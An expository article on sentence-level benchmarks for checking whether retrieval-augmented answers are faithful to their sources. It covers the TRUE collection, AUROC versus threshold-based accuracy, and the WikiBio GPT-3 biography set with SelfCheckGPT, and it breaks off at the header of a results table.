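# Sentence-level benchmarks for the faithfulness of long retrieval-augmented answers

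## What it means for a sentence to be faithful to its source

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to a language model's input before the model writes its answer. These systems still produce sentences that the documents do not support. A sentence-level faithfulness benchmark is a test set for programs, called detectors, that try to find such sentences. It consists of machine-written answers, the documents retrieved for each one, and a label for every sentence.

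*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name RAG for a system that coupled a retriever to a generator. The retriever compared each question with 21 million hundred-word chunks of Wikipedia and returned the closest few, and the generator wrote an answer from the question and those chunks. Later systems often paste the retrieved text into the prompt of a general-purpose model. Either way, the model also draws on what it learned in training. On one set of questions, when no retrieved chunk contained the answer, Lewis and colleagues' system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time. They counted this as a strength, but it also means that an answer can appear to rest on the documents when part of it does not.

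Faithfulness is harder to check in long answers. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for biographies, which averaged 7.9 sentences and 34.7 separate facts.

### The detection task

Wu, Gu and colleagues (2024) define the task formally in *Synchronous Faithfulness Monitoring for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which introduces a detector named SynCheck and a six-task benchmark to test it. Let x be the question or instruction, c the retrieved text, and s₁, …, sₘ the sentences of the answer. For each sentence sᵢ, the detector takes x and c as input, and possibly the other sentences, and scores how faithful sᵢ is to c. The benchmark supplies the correct labels, and a measure such as AUROC summarises how well the scores match them. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random unfaithful sentence as more suspect than a random faithful one.

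An answer can be faithful to its source without addressing the question well. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, instruct their annotators not to penalise an answer for poor fluency or relevance if the article supports its facts. Omissions do not count against an answer either, so one that only copies a single sentence from the source is perfectly faithful.

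### Faithful and factual

A statement is faithful if the source supports it and factual if it is true in the world. Take an invented passage about an invented lighthouse:

> Harrow Point lighthouse opened in 1874. It is 31 metres tall. The keeper's cottage is open to visitors from May to September; the tower is not.

Suppose the height is right but the date is a misprint, and the lighthouse actually opened in 1871. Suppose also that the tower is white, a detail missing from the passage.

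| Sentence in an answer | Faithful? | Factual? | Relation to the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is 31 metres tall. | yes | yes | supported |
| It opened in 1874. | yes | no | supported |
| It opened in 1871. | no | yes | conflicting |
| Its tower is white. | no | yes | baseless |
| It is 40 metres tall. | no | no | conflicting |
| Its tower is red. | no | no | baseless |

Of the two dates in the table, a faithfulness detector should pass the false one and flag the true one. Chen and colleagues' guidelines label an answer "Supported" if the article backs it, even if the answer is clearly wrong by common knowledge. Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *TRUE*, give the usual reason for being this strict, which is that whether a text agrees with a given source is a fairly well-defined question, whereas a judgement about truth in general depends on what the judge knows and believes. As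 a result, the detector does not flag a sentence that faithfully repeats a wrong passage, as Bouke (2026) points out in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*.

A faithful sentence can paraphrase the source or state a conclusion that a reader can draw from it, but it can't add information the source doesn't support, even if that information is true. In *RAGTruth*, a corpus of nearly 18,000 machine-written texts in which annotators marked the errors, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) treat a remark that a restaurant takes credit cards as a hallucination (the field's common word for unfaithful or false output) if nothing in the record supports it. They argue that models often get such details wrong, partly because the knowledge in their weights goes out of date. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal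 Reasoning Graph* (2026) reproduces a case from the corpus in which an answer describes making sesame milk by grinding the seeds and adding water. The annotator conceded that this might be correct but marked it anyway because the passages did not directly state it.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) disagreed with that rule in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They defended including true background knowledge if it makes a summary better, but their own data gave this view little support. Of the one-sentence news summaries by the best of their four systems, 26.9% were faithful, and only a further 7.8% were unfaithful but true. Newer models have learned far more than those 2020 systems, so the share of true additions may well be larger today.

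A benchmark's labels should follow the definition its builders intended. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) collected human judgements of factual correctness for 900 short answers to general-knowledge questions, then had language-model judges label the same answers. Changing the prompt to ask about factual correctness instead of faithfulness brought the machine labels closer to the human ones for most combinations of judge and answering model. The researchers do not object to faithfulness as a target for RAG, where it is often what people want to measure.

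### Baseless and conflicting content

Unfaithful content either contradicts the source (conflicting content) or adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts (baseless content). In Valjakka and colleagues' notation, where R is the reference text and c is here a single claim, a conflict is written R ⊨ ¬c, meaning that the text provides evidence against the claim. A claim is unfaithful under the weaker condition R ⊭ c, meaning that the text does not provide sufficient evidence for it.

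Niu and colleagues print a typical conflict. A passage on ultrasound scans puts the best pictures between 24 and 30 weeks of pregnancy, and the answer puts them between 20 and 32. Baseless content was considerably more common in their corpus, above all in answers to questions. (They also grade each kind as evident or subtle.)

Many papers describe hallucinations as "intrinsic" or "extrinsic", but not always in the same sense. Chen and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the source. Maynez and colleagues had earlier used the word for any misuse of material found in the source, such as a summary that calls Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London when the article mentions both Khan and the mayoralty but does not confirm that he had held the office. Counts of "intrinsic" errors from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

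### Which piece of text gets the label

Suppose a system with the lighthouse passage in its input answers a question about visiting:

> Harrow Point lighthouse opened in 1874 and is 31 metres tall. The keeper's cottage is open from May to September, and tickets cost £6. Visitors cannot climb the tower.

Only the ticket price lacks support. How bad the answer looks depends on the unit.

| Unit | Labels for this answer |
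|---|---|
| Whole answer | unfaithful |
| Sentence | faithful, unfaithful, faithful |
| Proposition | four faithful (opening date, height, cottage season, no climbing), one unfaithful (ticket price) |
| Span | "tickets cost £6" marked, the rest unmarked |

The usual rule gives an answer the label of its worst sentence, so one unfaithful sentence makes the whole answer unfaithful. Bouke writes this as Y = maxⱼ Yʲ, where Yʲ is the label of sentence j, with 1 for unfaithful and 0 for faithful. Honovich and colleagues likewise pass a summary only if every sentence in it passes. The rule makes sense for someone deciding whether to publish a text unedited, but longer texts are more likely to fail it. If each sentence independently had a 5% chance of containing an error, 14% of three-sentence answers would fail, and 40% of ten-sentence ones.

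Real data show the gap. In Wu and colleagues' test set of business descriptions by the model Llama 2 7B, 82% of the descriptions contain an error, but only 19.5% of the sentences do. (Their table heads the 82% column as faithful answers. The figures can only be the share with errors, since the training and test portions together reproduce the 888 erroneous descriptions in Niu and colleagues' count.)

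A sentence label doesn't show which facts in the sentence are wrong. The second sentence of the lighthouse answer would get the same label if the opening months were wrong as well, and the label doesn't show that the statement about the cottage is sound. Min and colleagues counted 4.4 facts per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. A middle label for partial support could mark such sentences, but Min and colleagues label propositions instead, warning that the definition of partial support may be subjective and lead to low agreement between annotators.

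Propositions also have drawbacks. A person or a model has to extract them, and checking each one alone can miss an error in how they fit together. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that merges two people named Dick Hanley. The paragraph scores 100% because Wikipedia supports every fact in it, even though it is misleading. Spans avoid the extraction step and show exactly where the error is, but annotators find it harder to agree on them. In Niu and colleagues' corpus, two annotators were consistent on 91.8% of whole answers and 78.8% of spans.

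Sentences are a compromise as the unit for judging faithfulness, but they are easy to split off and a system can act on them. Wu and colleagues use their detector to check each sentence as the model finishes it and to back up when one scores badly. Scoring sentences also helps judge the whole answer. When Bouke scored RAGTruth answers by their most suspect sentence instead of averaging the same signal over the answer, the AUROC for finding bad answers rose from 0.736 to 0.814.

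### Families of detector

**Entailment models** estimate whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. To check faithfulness, the source is used as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis. Maynez and colleagues found early evidence for this approach. Entailment scores correlated with human judgements of faithfulness at 0.431, compared with 0.197 for the best of the word-overlap scores then in common use. Their model was trained on pairs of single sentences, so it was not well suited to whole articles. *FaithLens* (2025), a compact trained detector, cites later work that adapted such models to full documents and then trained small checkers on synthetic examples to keep costs down.

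**LLM judges** are general-purpose language models prompted for a verdict. Chen and colleagues give the model the article, question and answer, and ask it to reason step by step before replying whether the article alone is enough to verify the entire answer. This kind of prompt produces only a yes or no, so Bouke uses the probability that the judge assigns to its verdict as a graded score.

**Signals from inside the generating model** need no separate verifier. The simplest is the probability the model gave to its own words, but low probability is a shaky sign that a sentence is unsupported, because a model can also give high probability to invented details. A better signal compares two runs over the same sentence, one with the source in the input and one without. If the average log-probability per word is −0.5 with the source and −2.0 without it, the gap of 1.5 suggests that the sentence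 depends on the source. A gap near zero suggests that the model would have written the sentence anyway, which is a reason to suspect that it is unsupported. The signal is weaker when the model can produce the answer without the source, because removing the source then barely changes the probability of even a well-supported sentence. The comparison also works with a model other than the one that wrote the answer, as with the models Bouke used for scoring, none of which had written the answers.

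Bouke compared all of these on the same 1,591 RAGTruth sentences, 213 of them unfaithful. The AUROC was 0.853 for an LLM judge and 0.831 for MiniCheck, a trained checker that read the full source. The gap signal reached 0.745, a standard entailment model 0.721, and word probabilities alone 0.657. The judge, at 14 billion parameters, was small by 2026 standards but still needed about 28 times as much computation per sentence as MiniCheck. The families also combine well, as in SynCheck, which feeds several internal signals and an entailment-style score into one small classifier.

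### Ranking generators and ranking detectors

Labelled answers can be used to benchmark generators or detectors. A generator benchmark compares the models that write the text by how often they err. For example, Min and colleagues reported that Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the facts in InstructGPT's biographies, 58.3% in ChatGPT's and 71.5% in those of PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine. A detector benchmark keeps the texts fixed and compares methods for finding the errors in them. Niu and colleagues used the same annotated corpus to count erroneous answers from six generators, from 401 of 2,965 for GPT-3.5 to 1,953 for Mistral 7B, and to test detectors.

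How well an automatic score ranks whole systems reveals little about how well it judges individual sentences. Honovich and colleagues objected that earlier studies had mostly checked such rankings, which leaves open how often the scores are right about a single text. A program that ignored the text and gave every sentence the average error rate of the model that wrote it would rank the models perfectly. But it could never identify the unfaithful sentence in an answer, because every sentence there would get the same score. It could even get a respectable AUROC on sentences pooled from several models, because some models err more than others. Wu and colleagues report their detector results separately for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, so differences between the two models' error rates can't inflate the results.

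## The TRUE collection and the choice of AUROC

Until 2022, researchers mostly developed faithfulness detectors for one task at a time. Detectors for news summaries and for chatbot replies used different datasets and kinds of label, so they were hard to compare. For *TRUE*, Honovich and colleagues converted 11 existing datasets to a single format and ran 12 detectors on them. They scored the detectors by AUROC and recommended that others do the same. AUROC is still the usual choice. *OpenHalDet* (2026), for example, uses it as the primary measure for comparing 16 detectors.

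### Eleven datasets, one label per text

Each item in the collection consists of a source, a text and a yes-or-no label for the whole text. Some of the original datasets had much finer labels. One of these is FRANK, a set of 2,250 machine-written news summaries introduced in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021). Three crowd workers read each sentence in the context of its summary and decided whether the article supported the sentence and, if not, what kind of error it contained. In a pilot study, annotators had agreed less when they rated whole summaries. With sentence labels, on average 91% of annotators agreed with the majority.

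Honovich and colleagues took the majority vote on each sentence of a FRANK summary and labeled the summary consistent only if every sentence was consistent. They did the same for the two QAGS datasets, whose annotators had also judged summaries sentence by sentence.

| Dataset | Kind of text | Items | Share faithful | A text counts as faithful if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | news summaries | 671 | 33.2% | every sentence passes by majority vote |
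| SummEval | news summaries | 1,600 | 81.6% | all expert annotators gave it 5 out of 5 for consistency |
| MNBM | one-sentence news summaries | 2,500 | 10.2% | most annotators found no hallucination |
| QAGS-CNNDM | news summaries | 235 | 48.1% | every sentence passes by majority vote |
| QAGS-XSum | one-sentence news summaries | 239 | 48.5% | every sentence passes by majority vote |
| BEGIN | dialogue | 836 | 33.7% | the source entails it |
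| Q² | dialogue | 1,088 | 57.7% | its one annotator judged it consistent |
| DialFact | dialogue | 8,689 | 38.5% | the evidence supports it |
| FEVER | claims to check | 18,209 | 35.1% | the evidence supports it |
| VitaminC | claims to check | 63,054 | 49.9% | the evidence supports it |
| PAWS | paraphrases | 8,000 | 44.2% | it is a true paraphrase of the source |

Giving each text a single yes-or-no label loses information. Pagnoni and colleagues could average their sentence labels, so a three-sentence summary scored 0.67 with one bad sentence and 0 with three. In the converted data, both summaries are unfaithful. The conversion also merges conflicting and baseless content. FEVER's annotators distinguished claims that Wikipedia refutes from claims it does not settle, but both now count as unfaithful, as do BEGIN's off-topic and generic replies. Honovich and colleagues argued that most datasets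 could supply only yes-or-no labels, and that such labels suit the practical job of filtering out bad texts.

PAWS fits the scheme least well, because a sentence that repeats only part of its source is faithful without being a paraphrase. Converting the paraphrase labels in PAWS to faithfulness labels still works tolerably, because the pairs that are not paraphrases usually contradict each other. The pairs were made by swapping words, so that a producer and a drummer, for instance, exchange roles.

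Small differences in sampling and conversion can change the base rate substantially. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), an earlier collection of six summary datasets, used a slightly larger set of SummEval summaries and also required top marks from every annotator. It counted 90.6% of the summaries as faithful, compared with 81.6% in *TRUE*.

The TRUE collection is a limited guide to long answers written from retrieved documents. Its texts average between 8 and 63 words, depending on the dataset. FEVER and VitaminC, which make up 77% of the items, consist mostly of claims that people wrote for those datasets. Honovich and colleagues also left out multilingual and multimodal tasks, and data-to-text generation, where the source is a table or a structured record.

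### The detectors and their results

Half of the 12 detectors began as general measures of text quality or similarity. BLEU, ROUGE and a simple F1 score count words or phrases that the text shares with the source. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, BLEURT predicts human ratings, and BARTScore uses the probability that a language model assigns to the text given the source. FactCC and CTC are models trained on artificial errors. The remaining four use entailment models or generated questions.

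The simplest of the entailment detectors, called ANLI after its training data, is a T5 language model with 11 billion parameters. It reads the whole source as the premise and the whole text as the hypothesis, and its score is the probability of entailment. (A T5 entailment model released with the collection later helped to label the SynCheck benchmark.)

SummaC, which Laban and colleagues introduced together with their collection, compares pairs of sentences instead. In one of their examples, an entailment model that compared the whole document with the whole summary gave an entailment score of 0.91, although the summary's last sentence had no support. SummaC scores every summary sentence against every document sentence and keeps the highest score for each summary sentence. The three summary sentences in the example get 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The version that did best on the 11 datasets then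 averages these scores to 0.67, so the two well-supported sentences partly hide the unsupported one. Using the lowest score, 0.04, would be stricter.

Q² checks a text by generating questions about it. For example, a text might claim that the (invented) Harrow Point lighthouse opened in 1871, when its source gives 1874. Q² picks out "1871", generates a question with that answer, such as "When did the lighthouse open?", and answers the question from the source. An entailment model then compares 1871 with 1874. The final score combines the results for all the questions. QuestEval uses the same general method but also generates questions from the source, so it measures relevance as well as faithfulness.

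ANLI had the highest average AUROC at 0.815, followed by SummaC at 0.814, Q² at 0.807, CTC at 0.794, BARTScore at 0.722 and the F1 score at 0.638. These averages cover nine datasets and exclude VitaminC and FEVER, because SummaC's entailment model was trained on VitaminC, which includes revised examples from FEVER. None of the top three methods scored highest on every dataset, and their mistakes differed enough that averaging their scores raised the AUROC to 0.860. Model size also mattered, as a smaller T5 model trained in the same way as ANLI scored 0.768. Later in 2022, Wu, Li and colleagues reached 0.848 in *WeCheck* with a model of only 435 million parameters, trained on machine-written texts labelled by other detectors.

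On BEGIN, counting shared words gave an AUROC of 0.864, higher than those of all three leading detectors. Faithful replies in BEGIN copy much more of the source than unfaithful ones, with an average overlap of 0.553 compared with 0.207. A high score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a detector can evaluate meaning.

Some of the labels were also wrong. Honovich and colleagues reread 80 items that all three leading detectors had misjudged and found annotation errors in 35. They also found errors in 10 of 100 randomly sampled items. On a balanced dataset where a random 10% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.90.

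### Why correlation gave way to AUROC

Earlier studies usually reported how well a detector's scores correlated with human judgements. In the system-level version, the researcher averages the detector's scores for each generator, averages the human scores for the same generator, and correlates the two lists. If x̄ᵢ and z̄ᵢ are the two averages for generator i, and there are N generators, then

r = corr{(x̄₁, z̄₁), …, (x̄_N, z̄_N)}.

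The correlation is often Kendall's τ, which compares rankings. Sixteen generators form 120 pairs. If the detector and the human judges agree on which generator is better in 90 pairs and disagree in the other 30, τ is (90 − 30) / 120 = 0.5.

With so few generators, the estimate is rough. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) report a 95% confidence interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for the correlation between one version of ROUGE and human scores on SummEval. They also found that the usual test is too easy because it includes generators of very different quality. Summarisation papers typically report gains of about half a ROUGE point, and differences smaller than that had almost no correlation with human preferences. Their human scores measured relevance and content, not faithfulness, but the statistical problem is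 the same.

Even a precise correlation would only have shown how well a detector ranks generators. Honovich and colleagues wanted to know how many unfaithful texts a detector catches and how many faithful ones it wrongly rejects. Both numbers depend on the threshold, the score at which the user starts to reject texts. Detectors do not share a scale, so they cannot simply share a threshold. Wu, Li and colleagues plotted the scores of three detectors with similar overall performance on the same kinds of summary. One gave many scores near both ends of the scale, while the other two gave confident scores only at the low end, so a threshold of 0.5 would mean something different for each.

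Laban and colleagues had solved this by choosing a separate threshold for each detector and dataset on a validation set, then reporting balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unfaithful texts caught and the share of faithful texts passed. They used balanced accuracy because the share of faithful summaries in their six datasets ranged from about 6% to 91%, and a detector that gives every text the same verdict scores 50% on this measure regardless of that share. They reported AUROC as a second measure. Honovich and colleagues used AUROC as their main measure because it requires no threshold, and reported accuracy with fitted thresholds in an appendix.

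### How AUROC works

Suppose a detector gives each sentence a suspicion score, where higher means more likely to be unfaithful. (Detectors that score faithfulness instead need only have their scores reversed.) For any threshold, the true positive rate is the share of unfaithful sentences that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of faithful sentences that it flags by mistake:

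TPR = unfaithful sentences flagged / all unfaithful sentences

FPR = faithful sentences flagged / all faithful sentences

Take five sentences. The two unfaithful ones score 0.9 and 0.4, and the three faithful ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Lowering the threshold one sentence at a time gives these rates:

| Flag scores of at least | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1/3 |
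| 0.3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these points, starting from (0, 0), with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. AUROC is the area under the curve. The curve has a height of 1/2 over the first third of the width and 1 over the remaining two thirds, so the area is 1/6 + 2/3 = 5/6, or about 0.83.

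The same number comes from comparing sentences in pairs. Two unfaithful sentences and three faithful ones make six pairs. The sentence at 0.9 outranks all three faithful sentences. The sentence at 0.4 outranks those at 0.3 and 0.2 but not the one at 0.7. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, again 0.83. The two methods agree because each step to the right on the curve corresponds to one faithful sentence, and the height of the curve at that step is the share of unfaithful sentences that score higher. With ties counted as half,

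AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs.

A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. A result well below 0.5 means the detector's scores contain information but rank answers in the wrong order. Reversing the scores turns an AUROC of 0.4 into 0.6. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a small test on 600 answers from compact models, found that three of six detectors gave higher suspicion scores to correct answers than to incorrect ones.

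AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving or squaring all five scores in the example keeps every pair in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.83. AUROC can therefore compare a detector that outputs probabilities with one that outputs log-probabilities. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, however, the original scores produce one correct flag and one false alarm, while the halved scores produce no flags because the highest is 0.45.

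A detector that gives only a yes or no has one useful threshold. If it flagged the sentences at 0.9 and 0.7 and passed the rest, it would catch half the unfaithful sentences and pass two thirds of the faithful ones. Many pairs would be tied, and the AUROC would drop to 0.58, which equals the balanced accuracy. An LLM judge that returns only a verdict can therefore score lower than the same judge with graded confidence, even if the verdicts are identical.

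AUROC also does not depend on the base rate the way plain accuracy does. Adding ten copies of each faithful sentence to the example would leave the true and false positive rates unchanged. *TRUE* describes the second quantity as precision, but the curve uses the false positive rate. Precision, the share of flagged sentences that are unfaithful, falls when unfaithful sentences are rare.

Most of the pairs behind an AUROC compare texts written from different sources, so a detector can do badly even if it always ranks two texts about the same article correctly. Suppose higher scores mean less faithful, and a detector scores the faithful and unfaithful summaries of one article 0.2 and 0.3, and those of another article 0.6 and 0.7. It ranks the summaries of each article correctly, but its AUROC is only 0.75 because the faithful summary at 0.6 scores higher than the unfaithful one at 0.3.

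This happens with real detectors. In *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022), annotators made 889 pairs by inserting a single error into human-written news summaries. BARTScore was among the detectors that most often gave the damaged version the worse score, but its AUROC tended to be poor. CoCo, which compares a summary's probability with and without the relevant parts of the article, also tended to have a poor AUROC. Someone choosing between two drafts about the same documents might reasonably prefer a detector of this kind. AUROC is more relevant for flagging sentences across many answers with one threshold.

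A high AUROC does not show what the detector relies on, as the word counts in BEGIN made clear. *PARALLAX* (2026) applies three checks to any AUROC above 0.85. It resamples the test set 1,000 times to see how stable the AUROC is, shuffles the labels to confirm that the AUROC falls to about 0.5, and compares the detector with a baseline that uses only surface features of the text. If the baseline does nearly as well, the detector may be exploiting a quirk of the dataset.

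### Opitz's test with thresholds

A user who wants to reject unfaithful texts must set a threshold at some point. Opitz (2024), in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, argued that AUROC gives too optimistic a picture because it leaves out this step, and tested the argument on the nine datasets behind the averages above. For each dataset in turn, Opitz used the other eight to turn a detector's score s into a probability that the text is faithful,

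p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁s)),

where β₀ and β₁ are the two fitted numbers. A text passed if p was above 0.5, and Opitz counted how many verdicts on the remaining dataset were correct. This resembles the position of a user who has labelled examples from elsewhere but none of the texts to be checked.

Ranking the detectors by accuracy instead of AUROC changed the order at the top. Q² rose from third (0.807 AUROC) to first (75.0% accuracy), and ANLI fell from first (0.815) to second (74.0%). The changes were larger on single datasets. On MNBM, BLEU ranked last of 11 detectors by AUROC but second by accuracy, with 89.8%.

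That last result is a reason to distrust accuracy. Only 10.2% of the summaries in MNBM are faithful, so a program that called every summary unfaithful would also score 89.8%. BLEU's AUROC on the dataset was 0.493, no better than chance. BARTScore, QuestEval and BLEURT had the same accuracy of 89.8%. ANLI had the best AUROC on MNBM, 0.779, but came tenth by accuracy with 73.6%, because it labeled many more summaries faithful, often wrongly.

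In SummEval, by contrast, most summaries are faithful, so rejecting everything scores only 18.4%. Six of the 11 detectors scored between 18.4% and 22.0%, including BARTScore, even though its AUROC of 0.735 means that it ranked the summaries fairly well. Base rates may explain these low scores, since only about 38% of texts across the eight datasets used to set the threshold are faithful. If a detector's scores carry little information across those datasets, the fitted probability stays near 38% for every text and never reaches the 50% needed to pass.

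Accuracy is also a weak basis for preferring Q² to ANLI. Q² led by 13.1 points on MNBM, but its 86.7% was below the score for rejecting everything. Without that dataset, ANLI has the higher average accuracy, 74.1% to 73.6%. Q² also led, by 75.7% to 74.7%, when Honovich and colleagues fitted each threshold on the same dataset they tested, so the change of order does not depend on using thresholds taken from other datasets.

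Opitz also reported Cohen's kappa, which adjusts accuracy for the agreement expected by chance, so giving every text the same verdict scores 0. On this measure Q² and ANLI tie at 0.407. The table compares six of the detectors, using thresholds fitted on the other datasets ("borrowed") and on part of the same dataset ("own"). The bottom row shows a program that always gives whichever verdict is more common in the data used for fitting, so its figures follow from the base rates alone.

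| Detector | AUROC | Accuracy, borrowed | Accuracy, own | Kappa, borrowed | Kappa, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 0.815 | 74.0% | 75.7% | 0.407 | 0.421 |
| SummaC | 0.814 | 73.6% | 77.7% | 0.345 | 0.414 |
| Q² | 0.807 | 75.0% | 79.3% | 0.407 | 0.451 |
| BARTScore | 0.722 | 58.2% | 70.2% | 0.088 | 0.289 |
| BLEURT | 0.714 | 55.7% | 70.3% | 0.189 | 0.260 |
| BLEU | 0.665 | 56.6% | 66.9% | 0.127 | 0.215 |
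| Same verdict for every text | 0.500 | 56.0% | 64.8% | 0 | 0 |

Much of the accuracy a detector gains from having its own threshold could come from learning which class is more common. That alone adds 8.8 points in the bottom row, while the average gain over all 11 detectors was 8.3. The kappa columns are better evidence, and they support part of Opitz's criticism. BARTScore ranked fifth of 11 by AUROC but last by kappa with borrowed thresholds, which cut its kappa to less than a third of what it was with its own. BLEURT's kappa fell to 0.014 when the thresholds came only from other kinds of task, such as when thresholds from dialogue and paraphrases were used to test summaries. ANLI and Q² lost little. The leading detectors therefore rank in nearly the same order whichever measure is used, but a detector with an AUROC of about 0.7 can be almost useless with a borrowed threshold.

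Opitz suspected that detectors with widely spread scores are harder to fit, since those that lost rank had an average variance of 0.12, compared with 0.05 for the others. This doesn't explain BARTScore, which lost rank although its scores varied least of all. A simpler explanation, at least for detectors that measure similarity, is that the usual level of the scores changes from one dataset to the next. The word-overlap figures in *TRUE* show how large the change can be:

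| Dataset | Average overlap, faithful texts | Average overlap, unfaithful texts |
|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | 0.553 | 0.207 |
| SummEval | 0.282 | 0.244 |
| PAWS | 0.938 | 0.934 |

A threshold of 0.4 suits BEGIN well, but in SummEval it would reject the typical faithful summary, and in PAWS it would pass the typical unfaithful sentence. An AUROC calculated separately for each dataset does not reveal this problem, because it compares scores only within that dataset. Anyone who wants to act on a detector's scores therefore needs some labelled examples of the kind of text it will check, even if its AUROC on a benchmark is high.

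## Biographies: the WikiBio GPT-3 sentences and FActScore

The texts in the TRUE collection are short, but by 2023 language models were writing much longer answers. Two research groups chose biographies to study the errors in these longer answers. A biography consists largely of dates, places, jobs and titles, which a reader can look up, and Wikipedia has reference articles on a very large number of people. Researchers can also make the task easier or harder by asking about more famous or more obscure people.

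To cover this range, Min and colleagues sampled 183 people evenly from 20 groups, formed by crossing four world regions with five bands of prominence. They measured prominence by the number of mentions in Wikipedia or the number of page views, whichever was larger. The share of ChatGPT's facts that Wikipedia supported fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became more obscure. It also fell towards the end of each biography, where errors can build on earlier ones.

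### The WikiBio GPT-3 sentences

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, built a set of labelled biographies to test a detector of the same name. They started from WikiBio, an older collection of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia biographies. To avoid very obscure subjects, they sampled 238 articles at random from the longest fifth. GPT-3 then wrote a passage about each subject from a prompt containing only the subject's name and a statement that a Wikipedia passage followed. The 238 passages contain 1,908 sentences, and annotators gave each sentence one of three labels.

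| Label | Meaning | Sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major inaccurate | entirely made up and unrelated to the subject | 761 | 39.9% |
| Minor inaccurate | partly wrong, but related to the subject | 631 | 33.1% |
| Accurate | correct | 516 | 27.0% |

Most sentences had only one annotator. Another 201 had two, and where they disagreed the researchers kept the worse label. Cohen's kappa was 0.595 for the three labels and 0.748 after merging the two kinds of inaccuracy, so the annotators disagreed more about how wrong a sentence was than about whether it was wrong. Later studies usually merge the two inaccuracy labels too, which gives 1,392 non-factual sentences and 516 factual ones.

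The errors are unevenly spread. In 32 passages, with 276 sentences between them, GPT-3 made up everything.

### How SelfCheckGPT scores a sentence

SelfCheckGPT needs no reference text. It assumes that a model that knows about a person will give much the same facts each time, whereas invented details will vary. The user sends the model the same prompt N more times, with a setting that makes the output more random, and compares each sentence of the original passage with each new passage. Manakul and colleagues set N to 20.

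In the most accurate version, an LLM judge reads one new passage at a time and decides whether it supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and an unclear reply as 0.5. If xᵢⁿ is the result for sentence i and new passage n, the score is the average:

S(i) = (1/N) Σₙ xᵢⁿ

Suppose GPT-3 writes that an (invented) mapmaker was born in Leeds and, in the next sentence, that she studied at Oxford. If 18 of the 20 new passages support Leeds and two do not, the first sentence scores 2/20 = 0.10. If three support Oxford, 16 do not and one reply is unclear, the second scores 16.5/20 = 0.83, so it is more suspect. A version that uses less compute replaces the judge with an entailment model and averages the probability that each new passage contradicts the sentence.

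The method fails when the model makes the same mistake every time, because it can't distinguish a repeated error from knowledge. It also takes a lot of computation, although fewer passages may be enough. With four passages instead of 20, the correlation between the detector's passage-level scores and the human scores fell only from 0.783 to 0.765.

### Reading an AUC-PR score

Manakul and colleagues reported AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, instead of AUROC. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are non-factual, and recall is the same as the true positive rate. A common way to calculate the area is to go down the ranking from the most suspect sentence, note the precision at each non-factual one, and average these values.

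In the earlier AUROC example, the two bad sentences scored 0.9 and 0.4, and the three good ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Precision is 1/1 at the first bad sentence and 2/3 at the second, so the AUC-PR is 0.83, by coincidence the same as the AUROC. Replacing each good sentence with ten copies leaves the AUROC at 0.83. But the second bad sentence then comes after ten good ones, so precision there drops to 2/12 and the AUC-PR falls to 0.58.

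The chance level also depends on which class of sentences the detector is meant to find. A random ranking has roughly the same mix of sentences throughout the list, so its expected precision is about the base rate at any threshold. For the non-factual sentences in WikiBio GPT-3, chance is 1,392/1,908, or 72.96%. If a researcher reverses the scores to measure how well the detector finds the factual sentences, chance is 516/1,908, or 27.04%.

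SelfCheckGPT with an LLM judge scored 93.42 on non-factual sentences and 67.09 on factual ones. Both figures describe the same ranking. One way to put them in perspective is to calculate how far each gets from chance to a perfect score:

(93.42 − 72.96) / (100 − 72.96) = 0.76

(67.09 − 27.04) / (100 − 27.04) = 0.55

This adjustment does not remove the effect of the base rate, since the two results still differ, but it shows how much of a score of 93 comes from the dataset. Manakul and colleagues also ran a harder test, which left out the 32 wholly invented passages and required the detectors to separate sentences with major inaccuracies from all others. Chance was 29.72 and the best score was 53.19, only a third of the way from chance to a perfect score.

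More recent detectors have gained little on the non-factual sentences. *FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) breaks each sentence into facts of the form (subject, relation, object), checks each fact against the new passages, and gives the sentence the score of its most suspect fact. *SelfCheckAgent* (Muhammed, Rabby and Auer, 2025) has the judge reason step by step before its verdict. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) reduces computation by turning a sentence's key details into questions and checking whether a model's answers match.

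| Detector | Year | Non-factual (chance 73.0) | Factual (chance 27.0) |
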